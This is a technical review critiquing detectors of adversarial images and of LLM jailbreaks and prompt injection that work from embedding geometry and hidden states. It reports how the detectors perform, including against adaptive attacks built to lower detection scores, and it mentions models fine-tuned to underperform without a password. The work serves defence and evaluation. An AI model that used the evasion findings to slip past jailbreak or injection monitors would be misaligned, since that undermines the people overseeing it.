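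Assuming a normal distribution doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose clean embeddings are normally distributed around the origin, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. The first axis is then the manifold, and 99.7% of clean points lie within α = 0.3 of it. The point (0, 1) is more than three times that far from the axis, but its average distance to clean points is 8.1, compared with an average of 11.3 between two random clean points. The theorem as stated is therefore false even when both assumptions hold.

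The reason is an identity that holds for any clean distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. For an embedding z′ and a random clean embedding u,

average of |z′ − u|² = |z′ − μ|² + trace(Σ)

The trace is the same for every z′, so the average squared distance depends only on how far z′ is from the mean. Moving z′ off the manifold increases the average only if it also moves z′ farther from the mean. This happens, for example, when the manifold is flat and passes through the mean, and the attack only adds a displacement perpendicular to the manifold.

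The paper derives a different movement. According to its first lemma, the optimal adversarial embedding is

z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z, with λ > 0

This multiplies z by λ/(s + λ) in a direction where the clean variance is s. The factor is always less than 1, so every component shrinks, including those perpendicular to the manifold, which the paper describes as amplified. In the example above with λ = 1, the clean point (10, 0.1) moves to about (0.099, 0.099), which is slightly closer to the manifold and much closer to the mean. Minimising |z′|² plus λ times the squared Mahalanobis distance between z′ and z gives the same formula, although the lemma is supposed to maximise that distance.

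Real CLIP embeddings aren't centred on the origin. Earlier work cited in the paper found that they lie in a narrow cone, so shrinking them towards the origin could move them away from their mean. But another cited study found that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie on two ellipsoidal shells. A shell is empty inside, like the circle, so a point inside it can be far from the shell and still be closer to the points on it, on average, than they are to each other.

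The detectors can work even if the theorem fails. The k-NN distance and LID depend on the nearest clean points, not random ones, so both would flag a point at the empty centre of a circle or shell. The Mahalanobis distance from a single mean would miss it. The paper's formula uses a single mean, but the researchers leave this score and kernel density out of their retrieval tests because those tests lack class labels, so they may have computed both scores separately for each class.

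### Results on known attacks

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all four scores had an AUC of 100% for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Detection was harder on ImageNet, and the table gives the scores' AUCs on that dataset, in percent. It also includes MCM, the only competing detector in this comparison, which is an earlier method designed to detect inputs from outside the training distribution rather than adversarial examples.

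| Model and target of the attack | LID | k-NN distance | Mahalanobis | Kernel density | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50), image embedding | 99.3 | 99.7 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| CLIP (ResNet-50), image and text | 99.5 | 99.7 | 97.3 | 99.3 | 80.8 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 91.9 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 92.2 |
| ALBEF, fused embedding | 78.8 | 51.9 | 81.4 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| ALBEF, image and text | 93.9 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 92.1 |

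Detection was weakest on ALBEF's fused embedding. Under this attack, k-NN distance was barely better than chance on ImageNet. Even the Mahalanobis score, the best of the four, flagged 65% of clean images at the threshold that caught 95% of adversarial ones.

k-NN distance, Mahalanobis distance and kernel density use only the image encoder's output. The attack doesn't target that output, so it may move it only a little. Mahalanobis distance did much better than k-NN distance on the same output, so the movement may be short but in directions where clean images vary little, as with the point (0, 1.5) in the earlier example.

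The variety of ImageNet probably contributes too. A batch of 64 clean CIFAR-10 images contains about six from each class, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so most images in a batch have no others from their class. Their nearest neighbours are already far away, which makes a small extra displacement hard to detect. On CIFAR-10, k-NN distance had an AUC of 99.3% under the same attack on ALBEF.

The researchers also tested image-text retrieval, in which a model matches photographs with captions, on the Flickr30k and COCO collections. For CLIP, LID and k-NN distance both had AUCs above 96% in every case. For TCL, however, the attack on the fused embedding reduced the AUC of k-NN distance to 32.9% on Flickr30k and 33.9% on COCO. The attacked images therefore tended to be closer to their clean neighbours than unaltered images were. This contradicts the paper's prediction that adversarial examples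 have larger k-NN distances, even though the attack was not designed to avoid detection.

### Results on attacks that target the score

In the adaptive version, the attacker also tries to lower the detection score by subtracting 0.1 times the LID or k-NN score from the objective that the attack maximises. The attacker computes the score using one batch of clean images and the detector uses another, so the attack can't exploit the exact neighbours in the detector's batch. The table gives the AUC in percent, first for the ordinary attack and then for the adaptive one.

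| Model and target of the attack | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50), image embedding | 99.99 → 67.82 | 99.97 → 74.47 | 98.45 → 83.81 | 99.54 → 93.14 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16), image embedding | 100 → 61.16 | 100 → 68.44 | 99.37 → 31.56 | 99.98 → 83.82 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 99.75 → 51.38 | 98.54 → 71.53 | 94.99 → 71.78 | 91.80 → 89.86 |
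| ALBEF, fused embedding | 54.84 → 49.82 | 57.02 → 69.88 | 74.26 → 89.83 | 79.85 → 92.31 |
| TCL, image embedding | 96.10 → 51.27 | 98.01 → 74.19 | 90.88 → 77.15 | 89.32 → 88.70 |
| TCL, fused embedding | 32.89 → 50.57 | 33.89 → 74.04 | 84.72 → 91.83 | 83.95 → 94.64 |

The k-NN results in *GeoDetect* don't support its conclusion that its detectors remain robust and reliably separate adversarial from clean inputs on all the models. On Flickr30k, k-NN distance is no better than chance for ALBEF and TCL and only moderately better for CLIP. On COCO, its AUC never exceeds 75%.

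LID's AUC stays between 84% and 95% on COCO but ranges from 31.6% to 92% on Flickr30k. The lowest value is for the ViT version of CLIP, where the detector gave adversarial images lower scores than clean ones more often than not. The researchers probably fitted the detector's logistic regression to the ordinary attack, because one fitted to these adaptive examples would be unlikely to rank them below clean images.

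The fused-embedding attacks show that the adaptive attack was poorly optimised. In all four cases, LID detected the adaptive attack more easily than the ordinary one, by 7 to 16 percentage points. An attacker who wants to avoid detection could use the ordinary attack, so LID's result against that attack is the better estimate of its performance here, for example 74% for ALBEF on Flickr30k. Part of the increase may come from a change in settings. The adaptive tests on ALBEF and TCL used batches of 32 images and k = 20 for LID, but the results for the ordinary attack are the same as in the earlier tests, which used 64 images and k = 40.

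A different weight on the detection score might also produce a stronger attack, because 0.1 may not be the best value for every model and score. But lowering the score may conflict with changing the model's output. The adaptive results don't include success rates, so some images that became harder to detect may no longer have fooled the model.

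## Adversarial prompts and the hidden states of language models

An attacker can change a pixel value by 3% of its range, but language models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker editing a prompt can only insert, delete or replace whole tokens. Replacing one token can reverse the meaning of an instruction, as when "always" becomes "never". Because even the smallest edit can change a prompt's meaning, the perturbation budget used for images has no direct equivalent for text.

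The best-known adversarial prompt is the jailbreak, which is written to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Most image experiments pair each adversarial example with a clean image of the same content. A jailbreak, however, differs from an ordinary prompt in its topic, in the harm that an answer could do and often in its style, and a detector may respond to any of these. Comparing plain harmless requests with disguised harmful ones changes both harmfulness and wording, so separating their effects would require harmless and harmful requests, each in both plain and jailbreak wording.

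### Hidden states by layer and token

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, turns each token into a vector and updates all the vectors at every layer. A hidden state is one token's vector at one layer, so a 50-token prompt in a 32-layer model produces 1,600 hidden states. In the models discussed here, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt.

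The model then generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token adds a hidden state at every layer. A detector can track how the hidden state of the prompt's last token changes from layer to layer before the answer starts, or it can track the hidden states of the answer's tokens as they appear.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, follow the last token of the prompt. Their detector, MTK, works in three steps:

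1. Collect 800 harmless prompts and 800 harmful requests, none of them jailbreaks, and store the last token's hidden state at every layer.
2. For a new prompt, sort these 1,600 references by distance at each layer, and average the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones.
3. Flag the prompt if its list of average ranks looks unusual to an isolation forest trained on harmless prompts. An isolation forest splits data at random thresholds and gives a high score to points that a few splits can isolate.

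If the ten nearest references are all harmless, their ranks are 1 to 10 and average 5.5. If 30 harmful requests are closer than any harmless prompt, the ten nearest harmless prompts have ranks 31 to 40, which average 35.5.

Zhang and colleagues expect a jailbreak to resemble harmful requests at some layers and harmless prompts at others. Jailbreaks made with the AutoDAN attack were closer to harmful requests in the middle layers and moved towards harmless prompts after about layer 22. The neighbours of Papernot and McDaniel's altered panda image changed in a similar way across layers.

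However, the detector doesn't use the order of the layers, because an isolation forest treats the ranks as separate measurements. The score also depends entirely on the harmful references, since without them the ten nearest harmless prompts would always have ranks 1 to 10. MTK therefore measures whether a prompt resembles known harmful requests more than harmless prompts, and a strange prompt far from both groups could still get ordinary ranks. Plain harmful requests should raise the score too, which is useful for filtering but makes the score less specific to attacks.

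The main test covered ten jailbreak attacks on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MTK trains on no jailbreaks, so none of the ten attacks were in its training data. The table gives the AUC in percent, averaged over the attacks, for MTK and seven competing detectors.

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 94.0 | 94.4 | 95.3 | 92.3 |
| SelfDefend | 84.8 | 83.7 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
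| HiddenDetect | 77.6 | 58.4 | 78.9 | 89.5 |
| HSF | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.8 | 71.0 |
| GradSafe | 81.3 | 63.2 | 47.3 | 38.0 |
| SaP | 63.3 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 53.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 55.8 | 81.4 | 53.7 | 57.8 |
| GradCuff | 64.7 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 66.8 |

MTK had the highest AUC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack, and its AUC ranged from 83.5% to 99.0%. SelfDefend, the strongest competing method on average, uses a second language model to assess the prompt. Against the GCG attack, MTK detected 93% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%.

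These results may be somewhat optimistic, because performance depended on the detector's settings in tests on Llama 2 with three of the attacks. The average AUC was 93.8% with the default 800 references of each kind, 83.8% with 200 and 90.6% with 1,600. Replacing the isolation forest with each of two other anomaly detectors lowered the average AUC to 87.8% and 81.4%. If Zhang and colleagues chose the defaults after seeing results on these attacks, that choice raised the main figures.

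AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, supplies about a third of the harmful references and all the requests behind the test jailbreaks, although the researchers say that the reference and test prompts come from different datasets. Unless they kept the individual requests apart, a jailbreak's nearest neighbour could be the request it disguises. This overlap probably isn't the main reason for MTK's success, because when another collection, SafeRLHF, supplied all the harmful references, the AUC was between 82% and 93%, depending on the harmless references.

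### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Zhang and colleagues tested whether alarming words alone trigger detectors, using harmless prompts such as "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?", which they call pseudo-malicious. They set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then ran it on pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench. MTK flagged 2% of these and detected 95% of GCG jailbreaks. SelfDefend detected 99% of the jailbreaks but flagged 55% of the pseudo-malicious prompts, and HSF flagged 32%.

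MTK flagged fewer alarming but harmless prompts than ordinary ones, probably because 200 of its 800 harmless references also came from OR-Bench. Adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data lowered their false positives too, but usually made them miss more jailbreaks. SelfDefend still flagged 26% of the alarming prompts. SaP flagged only 1%, but its jailbreak detection rate fell from 73% to 41%. The comparison doesn't include MTK without the 200 references, so it can't show how MTK would treat an unfamiliar kind of alarming but harmless prompt.

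The choice of ordinary prompts may matter as much. SmoothLLM detected 95% of GCG jailbreaks in this test and flagged 6% of ordinary prompts, which implies an AUC of at least 89%. In the main test, its AUC for GCG on Llama 2 was 55.1%. The ordinary prompts in this test were instructions from the Dolly collection, whereas those in the main test included messages that real users had sent to chatbots. Such messages may be much harder to distinguish from jailbreaks, though the two tests may also have differed in other ways.

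The tests show that MTK responds to more than alarming words. But none of these collections consists of harmless requests rewritten in the style of a jailbreak, so the tests don't show whether MTK would flag an elaborate role-play with a harmless purpose.

### TrajGuard

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, monitor the answer instead of the prompt. Their method first uses 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions to estimate a mean and covariance for each group at eight layers, after reducing the hidden states to 64 dimensions. For each token t of the answer, it computes

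r = (Mahalanobis distance to the harmless mean) − (Mahalanobis distance to the harmful mean)

which is positive when the hidden state is closer to the harmful group. TrajGuard averages r over the eight layers and recent tokens to get r̄, then updates a running score:

p_t = 0.2 r̄_t + 0.8 p_{t−1}

If r̄ jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, the score is 2.0 after one token, 3.6 after two and 5.9 after four. When the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and uses a language model to judge whether the text so far is safe. In the main tests, this judge is the monitored model itself. TrajGuard ends the answer if the verdict is "unsafe" and resets the score to zero if it is "safe".

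Jailbreaks often looked harmless at the end of the prompt, but their scores rose as the answer developed. The rise took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama 2 and was almost immediate in Vicuna. Liu and colleagues describe this as unmasking a disguised intent. A simpler description is that the hidden states resemble those of harmful text once the model starts writing it. The signal would then come from the content of the answer, whether or not an attack had caused that answer.

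The evaluation used 12 attacks built on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent, as judged by GPT-4o. It also gives the false positives each defence added for Vicuna on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Added false positives (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 57 | 75 | 75 | – |
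| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 21 | 26 | 24 | 8.4 |
| Self-Guard | 18 | 23 | 21 | 15 | 14.8 |
| Goal Prioritization | 7 | 24 | 44 | 23 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 12.4 |
| TrajGuard | 2 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 |

The "95% detection rate" that Liu and colleagues report is 100% minus TrajGuard's average attack success rate. By that measure, the undefended models would score 35%. The comparison also favours TrajGuard because Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard checked only the prompt, while TrajGuard's judge could also read part of the answer. TrajGuard's 1.5 points of false positives add to a rate that is already 37% for Vicuna with no defence, presumably because Vicuna refuses many of these questions. On ordinary instructions from Alpaca, TrajGuard added no false positives.

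The judge is responsible for most of this precision. Without it, the hidden-state monitor would have added 18.4 points of false positives on the harmless test sets. The monitor called the judge 0.47 times per question on XSTest and 0.06 times on Alpaca, so it is sensitive to topic. Liu and colleagues set the monitor's threshold so that 0.5% of the scores on harmless answers exceed it, but a 128-token answer has 128 scores, which gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

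A version without the monitor, in which the judge checked the answer every 40 tokens, added the same number of false positives as the full system but took about four times as much extra time. This comparison shows that the monitor saves computation, but it doesn't include attack success rates, so it can't show whether hidden states improve detection.

Results with a stronger judge give better evidence that the monitor works. When Liu and colleagues changed only the judge, using a version of Qwen3Guard trained on examples of the DeepInception attack, that attack's average success rate fell from 14% to 2.5%. In most of the earlier failures, then, the monitor must have raised an alarm that the original judge dismissed.

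The evaluation jailbreaks shared no prompts or templates with those used to select the eight layers. However, the selection rule itself is doubtful because it favours layers with small activations. It selects layers where a short random step moves a jailbreak's hidden state out of the harmful region, without adjusting the step's length for the scale of the layer's activations. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten would make the required step ten times as long.

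On the larger Qwen3-32B, the average attack success rate with TrajGuard was 5%. (The paper's text gives 0.05%, but its table lists the rates as fractions.) Liu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks as an open problem.

### Counting pieces and loops

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) describe whole clouds of hidden states with persistent homology, a method that counts the separate pieces and loops in a set of points at every scale. As a distance ε grows from zero, the method joins any two points closer than ε and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined.

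Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are four separate pieces until ε reaches 1. Then the sides appear, join the points into one piece and enclose a loop. The loop disappears when ε reaches 1.41, because the diagonals appear and the triangles fill the square. Each piece or loop becomes a bar that runs from the distance where it appears to the distance where it disappears.

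The study covers six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Its main attack is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a document that the model retrieves. Fay and colleagues drew 64 groups of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 groups of 4,096 poisoned ones at each layer they examined, and computed the bars for each group from the hidden states of the prompts' last tokens. A logistic regression on summary statistics of the bars distinguished clean from poisoned groups perfectly in every model.

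That result is for groups and is weak evidence about single prompts. If a measurement differed between clean and poisoned prompts by a tenth of its standard deviation, its AUC for single prompts would be about 53%. Averaging over 4,096 independent prompts shrinks the random variation by a factor of 64, so the group averages would be 6.4 standard deviations apart and almost perfectly separable. The groups also overlap, since each set of 64 groups would need 262,144 prompts without repeats and the dataset has only about 62,000. Many prompts must therefore appear in both training and test groups.

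In all six models, the pieces joined at larger distances in poisoned groups than in clean ones. Poisoned groups usually had fewer, longer-lasting loops. However, the number of loops showed no consistent trend in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and one of the two loop results reversed at layer 32 in two other models. Fay and colleagues call the pattern topological compression, although the poisoned points are farther apart.

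The average distance at which pieces join was the most informative statistic. It equals the average link length in the shortest network that connects all the points, so it is closely related to the k-NN distance. A more varied set of texts would also raise it. The poisoned prompts contain an extra task drawn from several collections, which may itself make them more varied.

Differences in wording may also make the task easy. In Mistral 7B, a linear classifier separated individual clean and poisoned prompts with 99.5% accuracy at layer 1, where the model has done little processing. Adding harmless extra instructions to some of the clean documents would help show how much of the difference comes from the attack.

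Fay and colleagues also found the pattern in two models they had fine-tuned to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so this isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

Another of their measurements takes one prompt at a time, plots each unit's activation at one layer against its activation at the next, and adds up the lengths of the loop bars. In Mistral 7B, clean prompts had more loop structure in early layers and poisoned ones had more in later layers, with a clear separation from about layer 12. Shuffling the units removed the difference. These are averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, so they don't show how well the measurement would detect a single attack.

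### Dimension and curvature for ordinary text

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) measured the geometry of hidden states on passages from Wikipedia articles, with no adversarial input. It studied six models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and used about 1,800 hidden states from each layer.

One estimate of intrinsic dimension used the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, averaged over the whole layer. The estimate peaked in the middle layers, at between 19 and 22 in every model, although the hidden states had 768 to 2,048 dimensions. This supports the premise that hidden states lie near a manifold of high codimension. The samples were small, which tends to make high dimensions look lower and may partly explain the close agreement between models.

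To assess curvature, Mabrok fitted a flat subspace to each hidden state's nearest neighbours and measured the share of their variance outside it. The share was around 0.00001, which he interprets as low curvature. But the share also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. On a circle of radius R, which has curvature 1/R, the share is about s²/(15R²) for points within a short distance s on either side of a given point. A few directions with very large variance would also make the share tiny, whatever the manifold's shape. The result shows that a flat subspace captures nearly all the local variance, but this is weaker evidence of low curvature than a measurement of the curvature itself would be.

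### Counterparts of the image results

Neighbour-based methods and Mahalanobis distances have carried over best from images to text. But MTK and TrajGuard both compare an input with harmful examples as well as harmless ones, so their success doesn't confirm that attacks lie far from all clean data. Both also describe a hidden state's successive values as a trajectory, but neither measures that trajectory's curvature.

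Language models show a partial counterpart to the rise in local intrinsic dimension. Fay and colleagues took each prompt's nearest neighbours and divided their variance outside the main direction by their variance along it. In the middle layers, this ratio was higher for prompts with injected instructions than for clean prompts, whether the model followed the instructions or ignored them, so a high ratio doesn't show that an attack succeeded. Attacks that the model refused lay in a region where the ratio was low.

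None of the four studies tests whether the image results on the curvature of the decision boundary or the loss, or on how adversarial training changes them, hold for language models. The sign of the boundary's curvature would also be harder to use for text, because ordinary text is often close to the nearest equivalent of a decision boundary, where the two most likely next tokens have equal logits. In Mabrok's six models, the two highest logits differed by less than 0.5 at 40% to 51% of token positions, so the most likely token there was less than 1.65 times as probable as the second.

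## Whether detectors carry over to new attacks and new models

Moving a detector from images to text is an extreme case of a problem that also arises between two image classifiers. Researchers fit a detector using particular attacks on a particular network, but anyone who deploys it will face other attacks and may later replace the network. Researchers use "generalise" for several kinds of success, each of which needs its own experiment.

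### Four claims and the experiments they need

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The same score works after recalibration | Refit the weights and threshold for each new attack or network, then test on fresh examples |
| A fixed threshold works on a new attack | Set everything using some attacks, then report the shares of clean and adversarial inputs flagged for others |
| A fixed detector works on a new network | Give the unchanged detector the new network's representations and report both shares |
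| The same geometric pattern appears in many networks | Measure the same quantity in many separately trained networks, with no detector |

*GeoDetect*, which calibrated its scores on the attack it tested, provides evidence only for recalibration.

The AUC doesn't measure how well a fixed threshold works. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for the training attack have mean 4 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.36 catches 95% of the training attack. If scores for a new attack have mean 2 and the same spread, the AUC is still 92%, but the threshold catches only 36% of the new attack. A new network can also shift the clean scores, so the same threshold may flag too many clean images.

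A detector trained on one network can fail on another even when both share the same geometric pattern. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes neither the network's output nor the distances between representations. A k-NN distance therefore carries over, but a logistic regression that puts a large weight on one of the two units now applies that weight to the other.

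### Training on PGD and testing on other attacks

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares an image's CLIP embedding with 70 general phrases in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food, and turns the similarities into 43 features. Most describe how high and how varied the similarities are within each category. Others measure whether related phrases get similar values, how far the two strongest categories are from their clean averages (a squared Mahalanobis distance), and how much a slight shift or blur changes the similarities. A small neural network combines the features into a score.

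This detector was trained on PGD examples and tested on four other attacks. MI-FGSM repeats the FGSM step with momentum, and Flow shifts the positions of pixels instead of changing their values. The table gives the AUC in percent, averaged over three image datasets and three versions of CLIP. The last column gives the AUC when the highest softmax probability alone is the score.

| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD | Softmax confidence |
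|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4 | 96.8 | 93.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8 | 95.0 | 87.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.1 | 94.5 | 78.1 |
| Flow | 99.6 | 92.8 | 85.3 |

AUC falls least on the attacks most like PGD. MI-FGSM follows the gradient of the same loss function within the same perturbation budget, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, the researchers even replaced the standard AutoAttack with a simple 20-step attack. Flow is the least similar to PGD, and AUC on it fell by almost seven points. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, catching 95% of Flow examples would mean flagging about 34% of clean images, compared with 2% for a detector trained on Flow.

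These results show that the learned weights carry over quite well, but the AUC doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on PGD would too. The complicated profile isn't always necessary, either. On Tiny-ImageNet, softmax confidence alone beat the PGD-trained detector in 8 of 12 comparisons.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also compared their detector with four geometric scores, using the same encoder, data splits and sample sizes. For each detector, they generated new examples designed to evade it as well. The comparison doesn't test unseen attacks. The table gives the AUC in percent, averaged over PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Flow.

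| Detector | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance | 69.2 | 73.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Kernel density | 68.9 | 75.2 |
| LID | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Response profile | 79.3 | 83.8 |

All four geometric scores did worst on Flow. This comparison is fairer than one between figures from different papers because the methods share a protocol, but it compares a network trained on 43 features with much simpler scores. Part of the network's advantage may come from having more features rather than from the text phrases.

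### Detection from the image alone

A detector can carry over to new attacks without using a network's representations. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers directly from an image's pixels. Nine describe the image's frequencies, 39 describe its changes in brightness, two describe its edges and textures, and one measures its difference from a reference set of normal images. A small classifier then uses these numbers to predict whether the image is adversarial.

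The detector's accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.75% when it was trained and tested on the same attack, and between 86.2% and 99.6% when the attacks differed. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. Replacing the protected network doesn't change the features the detector uses, but attacks on the new network may leave different traces in the image.

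The result offers another explanation for why representation-based detectors work. Attacks often add fine-grained noise, which a network's early layers can pass on to later ones. A detector that reads those layers may be responding to the noise, whether or not the image has moved off a manifold. Testing both kinds of detector on the same images, including clean ones with similar noise, would help separate these explanations.

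### Comparing neighbours in two spaces

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares an image's neighbours in a network's embedding space with its neighbours among images whose pixel values have been rounded to primes. A value of 0.38, for example, is treated as 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit determines whether it is rounded to 0.37 or 0.41. An attack should move the image towards the wrong class in the embedding space while hardly changing its neighbours among the rounded images.

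The two spaces have different coordinates, so the detector compares distances within one neighbourhood with distances within the other. It uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance,

GW² = minimum over all matchings of the average of ( d(x, x′) − d(y, y′) )²

where x and x′ are points in one neighbourhood and y and y′ are their matches in the other. Two triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5 have a GW distance of zero wherever they lie. The detector computes this distance and two comparisons of the neighbours' classes, once for the eight nearest neighbours and once for three cluster centres. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, makes the decision from these six numbers.

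It is unclear how much the primes contribute. With four decimal places, rounding changes a pixel value by less than 0.004, about one step of an 8-bit image, so the second space is almost the same as ordinary pixel space. Accuracy stayed near 95.5% with three to eight decimal places, and with eight, rounding changes a value by at most about two millionths. But replacing the primes with evenly spaced values reportedly lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%. These results are hard to reconcile unless the even spacing was much coarser.

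Kaul and colleagues also claim to prove that the gap between clean and adversarial GW distances grows with the size of the perturbation, but this doesn't follow from their lower bound. The bound starts from a gap in the clean neighbourhood and subtracts a term proportional to the perturbation budget, so it gets weaker as the perturbation grows. Such a theorem would make tests on individual attacks less important, but without it the case for the detector rests on experiments.

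For new attacks, they trained on FGSM and PGD examples made against ResNet-18 and tested on four others. For a new model, they trained on attacks against ResNet-18 and tested on attacks against another network, FourierNet. They ran four competing detectors themselves:

- Mahalanobis is the method of Lee and colleagues.
- Feature Squeezing compares the network's output for an image with its output for a smoothed copy.
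- MetaAdvDet learns to adapt to new attacks from a few labelled examples, and had one here.
- MagNet flags images that an autoencoder trained on clean data reconstructs poorly.

Only the first of these is a distance score in representation space. The table gives accuracy in percent, where 50% is chance.

| Network and test attack | Kaul and colleagues | Mahalanobis | Feature Squeezing | MetaAdvDet | MagNet |
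|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Carlini-Wagner | 97.5 | 71 | 90 | 49.5 | 60 |
| ResNet-18, Square Attack | 93.5 | 88 | 94.5 | 48.5 | 45 |
| ResNet-18, rotation and shift | 95.5 | 86 | 92.5 | 49 | 48 |
| ResNet-18, patch | 95 | 91 | 89.5 | 49 | 45 |
| FourierNet, Carlini-Wagner | 95 | 54 | 73.5 | 50 | 50 |
| FourierNet, Square Attack | 87 | 51 | 77 | 49 | 52 |
| FourierNet, rotation and shift | 94 | 64 | 74 | 49 | 53 |
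| FourierNet, patch | 96 | 57 | 72.5 | 47 | 49 |
| FourierNet, FGSM | 93 | 55 | 70 | 46 | 50 |
| FourierNet, PGD | 98 | 56 | 74.5 | 50 | 50 |

Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on a decision rule, so these tests could show whether a fixed rule carries over. But the rule may not have been fixed. If each test used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, we can calculate the false positive rate from the accuracy and detection rate. For Feature Squeezing, this rate is 10% in all four ResNet-18 tests, as expected from a fixed threshold applied to the same clean images. For the new detector, it varies from 5% to 11% on ResNet-18 and from 3% to 19% on FourierNet, so either the detector or its clean images must have changed between tests.

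Feature Squeezing's detection rate was still 84% or more on a new network, FourierNet, but its false positive rate rose from 10% to 44%. This would happen if it applied the threshold set for ResNet-18 to FourierNet's outputs.

Kaul and colleagues don't specify which network produced their own detector's embedding in the FourierNet tests. If it was still ResNet-18, the detector was tested on attacks made on another network, as LID was in Lu and colleagues' transfer tests, but not on a new network's representations.

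The competing detectors' results depend heavily on how the researchers set them up. Feature Squeezing trains on no adversarial examples, so every attack is new to it. In the main tests, it caught 57% of patch attacks and flagged 21% of clean images, while in the test on unseen attacks, it caught 89% and flagged 10% of clean images. Against the diffusion-based attack AdvAD, the Mahalanobis score for a vision transformer had an AUC of 88% but an accuracy of only 52.6%, because its threshold flagged nearly every image. A better threshold would have raised the accuracy without changing the score.

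The main tests count rotations by 8° and random changes to five pixels as attacks, although neither involves searching for a change that causes an error. The detector flagged 95% of the rotated images and 96% of the randomly changed ones. This adds to the number of attacks it detects, but also suggests that ordinary alterations could trigger it.

### Moving a detector to another network

In another study, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, tested what happens when the protected network changes and the detector has to read the new network's representations. Two networks may have different numbers of units at corresponding layers, and even layers of equal width can arrange the same information differently. Their method keeps part of the old detector and retrains the part that connects it to the network:

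1. At each of four stages of the old network, average the activations over the image and project them to a vector of 128 numbers.
2. Measure the cosine similarities between the four vectors, and train a small graph network that turns the vectors and their similarities into a detection score.
3. For the new network, freeze this graph network and train new projections, along with a correction to each vector.

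The correction is

corrected vector = new vector + 0.1 · tanh( R(new vector, old vector) )

where R is a small trained network and the old vector comes from running the same image through the old network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, no entry can change by more than 0.1.

The researchers trained detectors on ordinary PGD examples but tested them on four attacks that also tried to evade the detector. The table gives the AUC in percent for using the old detector directly, training a new one from scratch, and adapting the old one. The percentages in the headings are shares of the training data. Each figure is an average over the four attacks and three changes of network.

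| Data set | Direct | Scratch, 1% | Adapted, 1% | Scratch, 10% | Adapted, 10% | Scratch, 100% | Adapted, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33.6 | 86.7 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 88.8 | 93.2 |
| STL-10 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 56.4 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 87.0 |
| SVHN | 16.1 | 77.1 | 90.3 | 83.0 | 94.7 | 82.1 | 95.4 |

The detector did very poorly when transferred directly from ResNet-18, with an AUC of 14.1% on MobileNetV2 and 44.4% on ResNet-34, but the change of network is only one possible cause. MobileNetV2 has different layer widths from ResNet-18, so the old projections don't fit and the researchers used random ones. A detector that uses random projections should have an AUC near 50%, and an attack that lowers its score for adversarial images pushes the AUC further down. Testing the old detector on ResNet-18 under the same attacks would show how much of the loss comes from the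 change of network, but the study doesn't include this test.

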